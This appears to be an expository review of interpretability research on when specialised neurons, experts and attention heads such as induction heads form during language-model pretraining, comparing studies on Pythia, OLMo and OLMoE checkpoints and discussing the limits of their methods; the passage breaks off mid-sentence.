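# How specialised circuits form in early language-model pretraining, and how this compares with grokking

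## Circuits, modules, checkpoints and the meanings of "abrupt"

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Pretraining is the first and longest part of building one. The network predicts each next piece in billions of words of ordinary text. After every batch, an optimiser slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that define it) to make the pieces that actually came next more probable. Although nobody assigns jobs to the network's parts, some parts of a finished model matter a good deal for grammar, say, and hardly at all for arithmetic. Researchers want to know when this division of labour appears during pretraining, whether it develops gradually or in jumps, and whether it has much in common with grokking, a delayed jump in performance that small networks show on puzzle-like problems.

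### What a model is made of

The models in question are transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers for each position in the text. That vector is the residual stream. A stack of layers updates it, and each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both read the stream and add their output back into it, so that after layer $\ell$ the stream is

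$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, treats this additive form as central. The final vector is the starting vector plus the sum of many contributions, and a researcher can replace one contribution, let the rest of the computation run, and see how the prediction changes.

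An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weighted mix of the information there and at earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the current position. An MLP neuron works on one position at a time. It computes a single number, called its activation, from the vector at that position, then adds a fixed vector scaled by the activation back to it. After the last layer, the model converts each position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it measures how much more probable one answer is than another under the model.

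*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of models for this kind of research. One of them, Pythia-410M, has about 410 million weights and 24 layers, each with 16 heads and 4,096 MLP neurons, for a total of 384 heads and 98,304 neurons.

Each training step processes one batch of text and updates the weights once. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a step covers 2,097,152 tokens and the full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion tokens. Authors use steps and tokens more or less interchangeably to date events, but token counts are easier to compare between models because batch sizes differ.

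### Circuits and the faithfulness test

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with their connections, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. A component can be an attention head, a whole MLP block or a single MLP neuron, depending on the study. A common example task is indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer *Mary* over *John* as the next word.

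To check a proposed circuit for this task, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, prepare a corrupted prompt, the same sentence with Mary doing the giving, for which the right answer is *John*. They then run the normal prompt and overwrite every connection outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted prompt, so that most of the model carries information favouring *John*. If the model still outputs *Mary*, the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own, and they call it faithful. In practice, they search for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance, using up to 5% of the model's connections.

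This is a test of sufficiency, so it does not establish that the model needs the circuit. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often ask for necessity as well, meaning that the behaviour should suffer when the circuit is knocked out. A circuit can be sufficient but not necessary if the model has other routes to the same answer, which is common. The survey reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. If the circuit found at one point in training differs from the one found a thousand steps later, the model may have changed, or the search may have found a different one of several adequate routes.

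### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect exactly by replacing its activation with the value from another prompt, rerunning the model and recording how much the answer changes. Testing every neuron in Pythia-410M this way would take 98,304 runs per prompt at each checkpoint. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates all these effects at once, using one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass to compute gradients.

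Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, apply it to single MLP neurons. Their tasks consist of minimal pairs: an original prompt and an alternative that differs in one detail, where the detail flips the right answer. Neuron $i$ gets the score

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

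where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and $L$ is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the alternative's.

For example, the original prompt might be "The keys on the table", which needs *are*, and the alternative "The key on the table", which needs *is*. $L$ is then the logit of *are* minus the logit of *is*. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the plural prompt and 0.5 on the singular one, and that raising its activation by one unit would raise $L$ by 0.3. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. A neuron that responds just as strongly to the plural scores zero if nothing later in the network uses its output, because its gradient is zero. A neuron that could affect the verb also scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts. Han and colleagues sum the scores over all the examples in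 a task and keep the neurons with the highest positive totals.

The multiplication is the weak point because it takes the slope of the response to a neuron at one point and assumes that slope holds over the whole distance between the two activations. The estimate is off where the response bends. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares estimated with exact effects in five families of models. Its theory predicts large errors for Pythia-410M on the John-and-Mary task, but not for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. This is a concern because much research on training uses Pythia. However, Han and colleagues point out that the method scores near the top of a public benchmark for locating important components. It is probably sensible to treat a ranking of neurons by this score as a good first guess, and to require a direct intervention for any claim about particular neurons.

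### Overlap and modules

Once each task has its list of top neurons, a researcher can compare two tasks by counting the neurons on both lists and expressing that count as a fraction in one of two ways. Suppose each list has 100 neurons and they share 20. Single-sided overlap is the shared count divided by the length of one list, which is 20/100, or 0.20. Jaccard overlap is the shared count divided by the number of distinct neurons across both lists. There are 100 + 100 − 20 = 180 distinct neurons, so the Jaccard overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11. For lists of equal length, a single-sided overlap of $s$ converts to a Jaccard overlap of $s/(2-s)$, which is roughly half of $s$ when $s$ is small.

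The two most relevant studies here measure overlap between lists of neurons differently. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) reports single-sided overlap between lists of 983 neurons, the top 1% in Pythia-410M. Han and colleagues report Jaccard overlap between lists of the top 0.1%. Li and Li's overlap of 0.140 converts to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.075, but the two studies' figures still cannot be compared directly because the expected overlap depends on list length. Two random lists share 1% of their members on average if each contains 1% of the neurons, but only 0.1% if each contains 0.1%.

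A module is a group of components that matters much more for one family of tasks than for others. Unlike a circuit, it is defined without specifying how its components connect or what they compute. Modularity is the degree to which different families of tasks depend on different components.

High overlap within a family of tasks and low overlap between families is evidence for modules, but this evidence has all the weaknesses of the scores it is based on. Interventions give stronger evidence. Han and colleagues take the top neurons for one task, run the model on a second task, and give those neurons the activations they have on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy on the second task should drop if the two tasks share neurons that affect the answer, and should change very little if they rely on separate modules.

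### Induction heads

The best-studied specialised component is the induction head, which continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. Given the sequence A B … A, it attends to the earlier B and raises the predicted probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means that the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The second is copying, which means that the head's output raises the logit of whichever token it attends to. The tokens are random so that familiar phrases from the training data don't help with prediction.

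In the string "red fox ran red", the model has to predict what follows the second *red*. The position holding *fox* is useful, but the word *fox* alone doesn't indicate that *red* came before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds this information. It attends from each position to the one just before it and copies forward a record of the token there, so the stream at *fox* also carries the information "preceded by *red*". At the second *red*, the induction head matches the current token against these records, attends to *fox*, and boosts *fox* as the next token.

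The induction head cannot serve this purpose until the previous-token head exists in an earlier layer. Accordingly, Olsson and colleagues find induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. The circuit is more complicated in larger models, so the definition uses behaviour alone. A head counts as an induction head if it passes the test on random tokens, whatever its mechanism.

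The test gives a score, which can be small before it is large, so when an induction head "appears" depends on the threshold chosen. Here, "emergence point" means the step or token count at which a measure of a component first leaves its starting level, according to a stated rule.

### The public checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Most research on how circuits form relies on checkpoints that the model's developers chose to save, so the saving schedule limits what researchers can observe.

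Pythia has the best early coverage. Each of its models has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0 (before training), at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps to the end. Training has covered 1.07 billion tokens by step 512, 2.1 billion by step 1,000 and 4.2 billion by step 2,000. If a change starts and finishes between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the checkpoints can't show whether it took ten steps or nine hundred. There are also earlier gaps, such as between steps 64 and 128. To avoid these gaps, Li and Li retrained Pythia-410M from scratch with the same number of tokens per step and saved every step.

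The earliest trained checkpoints of the OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, come later in training than Pythia's. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) follows grammatical features through the training of OLMo 1B, starting from a checkpoint at 2 billion tokens. The first available checkpoint of the newer OLMo 2 7B is at 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). To support research on the early period, Allen AI reran the training of OLMo 2 1B from the same initial weights and released the checkpoints as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. This set has a checkpoint at step 0 and one every 1,000 steps up to 37,000. Step 10,000 is at 21 billion tokens, so the first trained checkpoint is at about 2.1 billion, by which point Pythia has eleven. The rerun differs slightly from the original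 because training on this hardware is not deterministic.

OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, is the hardest case. It sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. *Output Dilution* (2026) counts 244 public checkpoints, but they are 5,000 steps apart and the first is at 20 billion tokens. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that by then up to about 60% of expert choices already match those of the finished model, so many of these choices form before the first public checkpoint.

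### Three claims inside "phase transition"

Authors often describe the appearance of a head or an ability as a "phase transition" or "phase change". Either term can refer to three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In its weakest sense, "abrupt" means that some curve changes quickly. Bayazit and colleagues use "phase transition" this way, for sudden jumps in accuracy, loss or the similarity of activations. In one of their examples, Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement goes from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. The rise looks steep on a linear time axis, since it takes little more than 1% of the run, but fairly gentle on a logarithmic axis, where it spans a thirtyfold increase in training. A claim that a change is abrupt should therefore state the measure and the time axis. Here, an abrupt change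 is one that takes a small part of training, whatever its cause.

A stronger claim is that the model now produces its answers by a qualitatively different mechanism. A steep curve cannot establish this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. They use "phase transition" broadly, for qualitative shifts, without assuming that behaviour and internals change together or discontinuously. To support a claim about mechanism, researchers have to examine the model's internals before and after the change, preferably with interventions.

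Physicists use "phase transition" in a stricter sense again. When water boils, its density jumps at a specific temperature, and the mathematics describes the jump as a singularity, a point where a quantity or one of its derivatives is discontinuous or becomes infinite. This happens only in the limit of infinitely many particles. In a finite system, the change is smooth when examined closely enough, and it gets sharper as the system grows. A single training run therefore cannot show a phase transition in this sense, however steep its curves. Researchers would need to compare systems of increasing size to see whether the change sharpens as the theory predicts.

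In grokking, a network starts to generalise to held-out examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have seen this almost exclusively in closed-domain problems. The standard example is modular arithmetic in small networks.

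## Specialised groups of neurons in finished models and in their earlier checkpoints

The broadest evidence that finished models have specialised groups of neurons comes from Han and colleagues, who took their categories from neuroscience. In the human brain, largely separate networks support language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds. The study groups its 46 tasks into four matching domains. The tasks include subject–verb agreement, judging whether a rubber duck floats, and inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. Assigning tasks to domains took some guesswork, because neuroscientists have not tried many of these exact tasks on people.

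### Four domains in six large models

The six models have 24 to 123 billion weights and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Their developers had fine-tuned all six to follow instructions. For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the tasks where it answered both halves correctly for at least 60% of the minimal pairs (random guessing would give 25%). They then used attribution patching to list the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task. This gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

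Two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons on average (a Jaccard overlap of 12.9%), compared with about 6% for two tasks from different domains (a Jaccard overlap of 3.0%). These modules are therefore fairly loose. Tasks from different domains also share far more neurons than expected by chance, since two random lists of this length would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05%. Still, the overlaps have enough structure for a clustering algorithm to recover most of the four domains without seeing the labels. Its groups score 0.78 for agreement with the domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

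The interventions are stronger evidence than the overlaps. Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model performed a second task, replaced those neurons' activations with activations from alternative prompts. Accuracy on the second task fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table breaks the results down by the domain that supplied the neurons.

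| Domain | Tasks | Jaccard overlap, same domain | Jaccard overlap, other domains | Accuracy lost, same domain (points) | Accuracy lost, other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language stands apart most clearly. Social reasoning is the weakest case, and its difference in lost accuracy is not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

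The size of these losses depends on the intervention. Activations from the alternative prompt carry evidence for the wrong answer, so inserting them does more than silence the neurons. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried a neutral replacement, setting each neuron to its average activation. The loss fell from 19.6 points to 6.2 within the language domain, from 32.9 to 8.0 within formal reasoning, and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were smaller still, so the modular pattern remains. But the model evidently still performs fairly well without its top 0.1% of neurons for a task, so these neurons can change the answer when they carry misleading information but are not indispensable.

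The pattern also weakens as the lists get longer. Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5% (14.1% against 10.2%). Part of this drop is expected, because longer lists from a fixed pool overlap more by chance. The rest suggests that specialisation is concentrated in a small number of high-ranking neurons, and that a much larger population below them serves many kinds of task.

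Similarity in the prompts' meaning probably explains some of the neuron overlap between tasks in the same domain, but not all of it. Physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention feelings, so a model might group them by vocabulary without doing any reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks again using four measures of prompt similarity. The best measure, based on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning), scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, half the score for neurons. Sharing a domain also still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for text similarity, although the effect was much smaller with sentence embeddings as the control than with the other three measures.

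Han and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million weights as a further check. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in just 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The last three scores are below chance because GPT-2 tends to rank the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. Its neuron overlaps separated language from the three kinds of reasoning, but did not separate those three from each other. When Han and colleagues left out the language tasks, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was small and only borderline significant.

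Han and colleagues conclude that the modular organisation depends on being able to do the tasks. If so, the divisions between kinds of reasoning should appear during training as the abilities do. But GPT-2 is weak evidence for their conclusion. It is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, was trained on different text and had no instruction tuning, and any of these differences could explain the result. The conclusion is also close to a tautology, because a model that gives the same answer to both prompts isn't computing the difference between them, and attribution patching can hardly find the neurons for a computation that does not take place. Early checkpoints of the large models would make a better baseline, but Han and colleagues studied only finished models.

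The broad split between language and other abilities fits with other work. Han and colleagues report that Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) found some separation between circuits for formal linguistic tasks, such as syntax and word meaning, and circuits for functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. That comparison groups all kinds of reasoning together, so it cannot show whether different kinds use separate circuits.

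### Why heads and blocks give a different answer

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a result that at first seems to contradict these findings. The study covered five models with 2 to 4 billion weights and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the John-and-Mary task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. Li and Subramani scored the models' parts with two refinements of attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which helps where the model's response is nonlinear. RelP modifies the gradient to bring the estimate closer to the real effect of patching.

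They ran the analysis twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the top 10% of units. The task's circuit consists of the units on at least half of those lists.

The study tested whether each circuit is specific to its task by setting all the circuit's units to zero and measuring how much accuracy on the task fell. It compared this drop with the average drop on the same task when the circuits for the other five tasks were zeroed. For circuits of heads and blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP. For example, zeroing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on the science questions about as much as zeroing the science circuit did. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points under EAP-IG and 26.8 under RelP.

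The circuits overlap mostly because each one includes nearly all of a model's MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 26 layers with eight heads and one MLP block each, making 234 units. The top 10% is 24 units. Under EAP-IG, nearly all of these are MLP blocks, and for addition the average list has 23.7 blocks and 0.3 heads. Any two lists of 24 blocks from the same 26 must share at least 22, so their Jaccard overlap is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks. Each block contains 9,216 neurons, so addition and Boolean logic could use entirely different neurons in every block and their circuits would still look almost identical.

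Gemma shows this pattern most strongly, but the other models show it too. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits share 17 units, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two pick out relevant words on every task. These look like general-purpose parts that any task would need.

The two studies agree where they overlap, at the level of neurons. Li and Subramani find strong specificity there in smaller models, using mostly different tasks and different scoring methods, which makes Han and colleagues' result seem more reliable. Li and Subramani's negative result applies to larger units, each of which contains neurons for many tasks. It also means that a shared head or block is poor evidence that two tasks share an algorithm, because every task may need that part.

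Neurons have a drawback too, because different examples of the same task use different ones. Li and Subramani measure this with *reuse*, the share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit. Under EAP-IG, median reuse is 88.6% for heads and blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. Even 3.9% is far from random. If each example's top 10% were chosen at random, practically no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 lists, and the circuit would be empty. Still, the neurons that characterise addition as a task are a small minority of those that matter for any particular sum. Han and colleagues also combine examples, by summing each neuron's score over all of them, so a module of neurons found by either method describes a task in the aggregate.

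In the John-and-Mary task, zeroing the aggregate's circuit of neurons leaves accuracy unchanged, so the aggregate misses the important part entirely. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B when they used learned features in place of neurons. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a model's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Their explanation is that the features common to all the examples encode the sentence template, while those used to pick the right name vary from example to example. Across the six tasks, circuits of features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent, so switching to features doesn't remove the trade-off.

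Disagreement between methods also makes it harder to track particular neurons through training. EAP-IG and RelP find quite different neurons for the same task in the same model, with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.16. Both methods show that neurons are specific to tasks, so that finding is reasonably safe, but it is much less certain which neurons belong on any one list.

### Experts settle before neurons

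*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to follow modules through training. Zhang and colleagues pretrained two models from scratch, T5 and Switch Transformer. T5 is an ordinary transformer, in which every neuron processes every token. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, here with 16 experts in every second layer, so its neurons are already divided into groups. For T5, Zhang and colleagues formed comparable groups after training by putting neurons with related activity together. This labelled the neurons without changing the model's computation.

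Zhang and colleagues then scored every neuron on 576 yes-or-no distinctions: 529 between two senses of a word, 39 between true and false statements of fact, and 8 from standard language benchmarks. A neuron scores highly if its peak activation in a sentence reliably predicts the right label, and an expert's score is the average over its neurons. These scores show what information a researcher could read from a neuron, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the researchers added noise to the highest-scoring experts in T5's last four layers. Disturbing about 3% of the model's experts reduced benchmark accuracy to near chance.

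To trace development, they ranked the experts for each distinction at every checkpoint and measured the correlation between each ranking and the next, where 1 means an identical order. They did the same for neurons. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts and about 75% for neurons. The share of experts with an unusual concentration of neurons for one function also rose quickly and then levelled off, although in Switch Transformer it fluctuated considerably at around 20,000 steps. They infer from this that pretraining builds a modular structure first and fills in the functions of individual neurons later.

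Averaging alone could produce part of this result. An average over many neurons is steadier than any one of them, so even meaningless groups should appear to settle early. Zhang and colleagues compared the real experts with random groups and found that the real experts settled faster. For T5, however, they took the groups from the final checkpoint. Those groups are coherent at the end of training by construction, which may exaggerate their stability earlier on. Switch Transformer is the cleaner test because its experts are fixed from the start.

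A bigger problem is that comparing neighbouring checkpoints measures only how fast the ranking is changing. A correlation of 0.9 means that the ranking has changed little since the last checkpoint, but many small changes could still add up to a very different final ranking.

### OLMoE from 20 billion tokens onwards

They do add up in OLMoE, whose pretraining Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, followed through 34 checkpoints, from 20 billion tokens to about 5 trillion. Their domains are kinds of text, such as chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and computer code. They score a neuron by the size of what it adds to the residual stream as the model reads that text:

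$$I_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\, a_i(t)\big)^2}.$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $w_i$ is the fixed vector that the activation scales, and $p(t)$ is the weight the model gives to that neuron's expert, which is zero when the model sends the token to other experts. The score doesn't use correct answers or gradients, so a neuron can score highly without affecting any particular prediction.

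In each layer, Zhou and colleagues select the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text (4,096 of 65,536 in OLMoE) and report the single-sided overlap between these lists. Their "same-domain" figure compares lists from two separate samples of the same kind of text, so it measures how repeatable the selection is. This makes it much higher than Han and colleagues' same-domain figure, which compares different tasks.

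At the first checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, same-domain overlap is already 70.53%, compared with 20.80% across domains and 6.25% for random lists. The gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap stays between 48.05 and 49.74 points for the rest of pretraining, while the model trains on about 250 times as much text as it had by the first checkpoint. OpenMoE, another mixture-of-experts model, has a smaller gap of 30 to 35 points, with no sign of steady growth between 200 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens.

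Zhou and colleagues ran two checks on finished models that help to interpret this gap. Because different kinds of text use different words, they recomputed the overlaps using only the few token types that appear in every sample. Between 74% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the model, so the same token evidently engages different neurons in different contexts. They also compared multiple-choice questions with free-form text on the same subject. The overlap was only 35%, compared with more than 60% between two samples in the same format. Format therefore has a strong effect of its own, which is a reason for some caution about Han and colleagues' physical domain, where seven of the nine tasks use the same prompt layout.

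Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons from finished models. Deleting the top 10% of neurons for code reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4% or less in all six models they tested, while deleting a random 10% never lowered a score by more than 16 points on any benchmark, so the code neurons are clearly needed for code. But they tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had deleted. This experiment therefore can't show whether the other abilities survived, and their case for separate modules depends on the overlaps.

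Although the gap barely changes, the ranking of neurons at OLMoE's first pretraining checkpoint has a correlation of only 0.337 with the ranking at its last. Zhou and colleagues infer that the neurons specialised for each domain keep changing while the strength of the specialisation stays constant. This seems right, but the correlation covers every neuron in a layer, most of which never rank among the top 4,096, so it does not show how many of those top neurons were replaced.

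The same data help clarify what Zhang and colleagues found. Between neighbouring OLMoE checkpoints, the median correlation is 0.99 for expert rankings and 0.94 for neuron rankings, so experts again look more stable. From the first checkpoint to the last, however, the average correlation is only 0.433 for experts and 0.337 for neurons, so expert rankings end up changing nearly as much. This fits a coarse-to-fine account of the pace of change, but not the idea that pretraining fixes a layout of modules early on and then only adjusts the details.

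The experts are not the modules either. In the finished OLMoE, about 17% of experts are enriched for a given domain, meaning they hold more than their share of the neurons selected for that domain alone. These experts hold 72% of such neurons, but they receive 30% of the routing for their own domain and still receive about 17% of the routing for other domains. Experts fall between neurons and MLP blocks in both size and degree of specialisation.

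### Early separation with changing members

In Li and Subramani's one result from training, circuit reuse in OLMo 2 1B is highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declines over the rest of pretraining. This seems to be evidence against modules becoming more sharply defined, since one might then expect reuse to increase.

But the decline in reuse is not evidence against early modules, because reuse measures agreement between examples of a *single* task, not separation between tasks. If a model at first handled every sum with the same few units and later used extra ones for sums that involve carrying, reuse for addition would fall even if the new units had no role in other tasks. Separation could meanwhile rise, fall or stay the same. The accuracy of the model Li and Subramani studied was also around chance for most of training, which is why they found their knock-out tests on these checkpoints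 hard to interpret. Early in training, the consistently high-ranking units may simply be ones that shift the model's output on any prompt.

The evidence suggests that groups of neurons for different kinds of text separate early, although their members change. OLMoE's gap is fully in place after 0.4% of pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues' two models also reach a plateau early. Separation that keeps growing is more plausible for the finer divisions between kinds of reasoning, because a model can treat Chinese and Python differently long before it can work out what sinks or who feels ashamed. The GPT-2 comparison, though flawed, suggests that a model needs these reasoning abilities before the divisions can form. Both patterns could hold in the same model. Testing this would require running a battery like Han and colleagues' on checkpoints from before and after a model learns the tasks.

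Most of these results start too late to show how the separation begins. Pythia-1B has learned subject–verb agreement well before the point in training where the OLMoE and OpenMoE checkpoints begin. The gap in OLMoE could have opened in a single jump or built up gradually over the first 20 billion tokens. Some of it might even predate training, since Chinese and code give different inputs even to a network with random weights, and its most active neurons could differ as a result. Zhou and colleagues have no untrained checkpoint with which to check this. In Zhang and colleagues' untrained models, overlap was about 1%, the level expected by chance, even between distinctions of the same type, so by their measure training creates the groups.

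The peak in OLMo 2 1B has a similar problem, because a window of 32 billion tokens is wide enough to contain the whole early period. Zhang and colleagues' curves cover the start of training, but their 15% figure marks when expert rankings begin to change more slowly, which may be well after specialisation first appears. Finding when specialisation emerges requires saving checkpoints much more often at the very start of training, as in Li and Li's step-by-step run of Pythia-410M.

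## When attention heads and features appear in saved checkpoints

Early training is better documented for attention heads than for neurons, because researchers can run simple tests for several kinds of head on any checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues used such tests to follow 34 transformers through training. They found that induction heads form within a short period early on, and that several broader measurements change at the same time.

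### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

One of these measurements is of in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text better, without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues measure it by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss at the 500th token is less than 0.15 nats (natural-log units) below the loss at the 50th. By about 5 billion tokens, the difference is roughly 0.4 nats, and it stays there for the rest of training. At that difference, the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

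In the same window, some heads' scores on the prefix-matching test rise steeply. The training loss, which otherwise falls more and more slowly, briefly falls faster, making a visible bump in the curve. One-layer models, which cannot build the usual induction circuit, have no bump and gain little in-context learning.

The individual predictions that change are the ones an induction head should affect. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that have passed through the window are better at completing "Dursleys" after it has appeared once. They are worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

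All this is correlational, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can see. In a modified architecture, each head blends every key with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The key at each position now carries information about the preceding token, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change do show the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models show it earlier than usual.

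The most direct evidence comes from removing heads. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminates almost all in-context learning. The result is harder to interpret in small models with MLPs, because removing a head also disrupts what the MLPs compute from its output.

For the full-scale models, which have 13 million to 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues had no complete set of knock-outs and only 14 or 15 snapshots per model, spaced at doublings of the step count. In the four smaller of these models, the snapshots near the window are at 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside it. Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for large models correlational. They suggest that models may instead be learning to combine heads across layers in general during the window, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that also help in-context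 learning.

The evidence that induction heads cause the jump is therefore strong for small models. For large models, it supports a contribution of unknown size. The training schedule alone does not determine when the change happens in small models, because the two-layer models with blended keys changed earlier under the same schedule. The schedule is still a minor complication, since the learning rate stops rising at 1.5 billion tokens, within the 1 to 3 billion range where the small models change.

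### Similar dates in small and large Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues dated the appearance of other kinds of attention head, using every public checkpoint of the Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Their four tasks were the John-and-Mary task, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun that fits a name earlier in the sentence, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

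At each checkpoint they used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each task, then scored the heads in the circuits for Greater-Than and the John-and-Mary task on four behaviours. Besides induction heads, they looked for:

- successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as *Friday* after *Thursday*;
- name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name in the John-and-Mary task and copy it;
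- copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared and that the model currently rates as likely.

In most of the models, induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models learn the Greater-Than task almost immediately afterwards. Successor heads appear at about the same time. Name-mover heads appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while or just before the models improve on the John-and-Mary task. Copy-suppression heads appear over the same period, but their speed and strength vary more between models.

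Above a certain size, larger models do not learn the tasks any sooner. The two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, learn the John-and-Mary task at about the same pace as the 160-million-weight model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the heads can form only so fast, which limits how soon the abilities can appear. However, all Pythia models train on the same text with the same batch size, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independently designed models would be. Controlled runs that vary the training set-up can separate these influences, and they have produced a law that predicts when induction heads form.

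Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared three models of different design: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. Xu ran each on random tokens containing one repeated pair, A B … A, at eight to ten checkpoints. A head's selectivity is its attention to the token an induction head should pick out, divided by a baseline for the other positions. Heads with a selectivity above 50 count as induction heads. If the baseline is the average attention to the other positions, a head in these 256-token sequences qualifies with about a sixth of its attention on the right token. Xu tests only where a head attends, whereas Olsson and colleagues also require it to copy the token it attends to.

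By this rule, Pythia 1B has at least three induction heads by 6 billion tokens, OLMo 1B by 23 billion, and OLMoE by 20 billion, its first public checkpoint. These dates are upper limits. Pythia's is a loose one because Xu's main series skips from 1.07 to 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate check at 2.1 billion, Xu found a head with a selectivity of 125, which agrees with Tigges and colleagues. Xu's figures for OLMo conflict, since one table shows a head passing the test at 2 billion tokens while the text puts the first at about 10 billion. The later dates for OLMo and OLMoE are therefore poor evidence that they form induction heads later than Pythia.

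Xu also looked for an earlier internal sign that a head is about to specialise. The proposed sign is the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a head's outputs use across many prompts:

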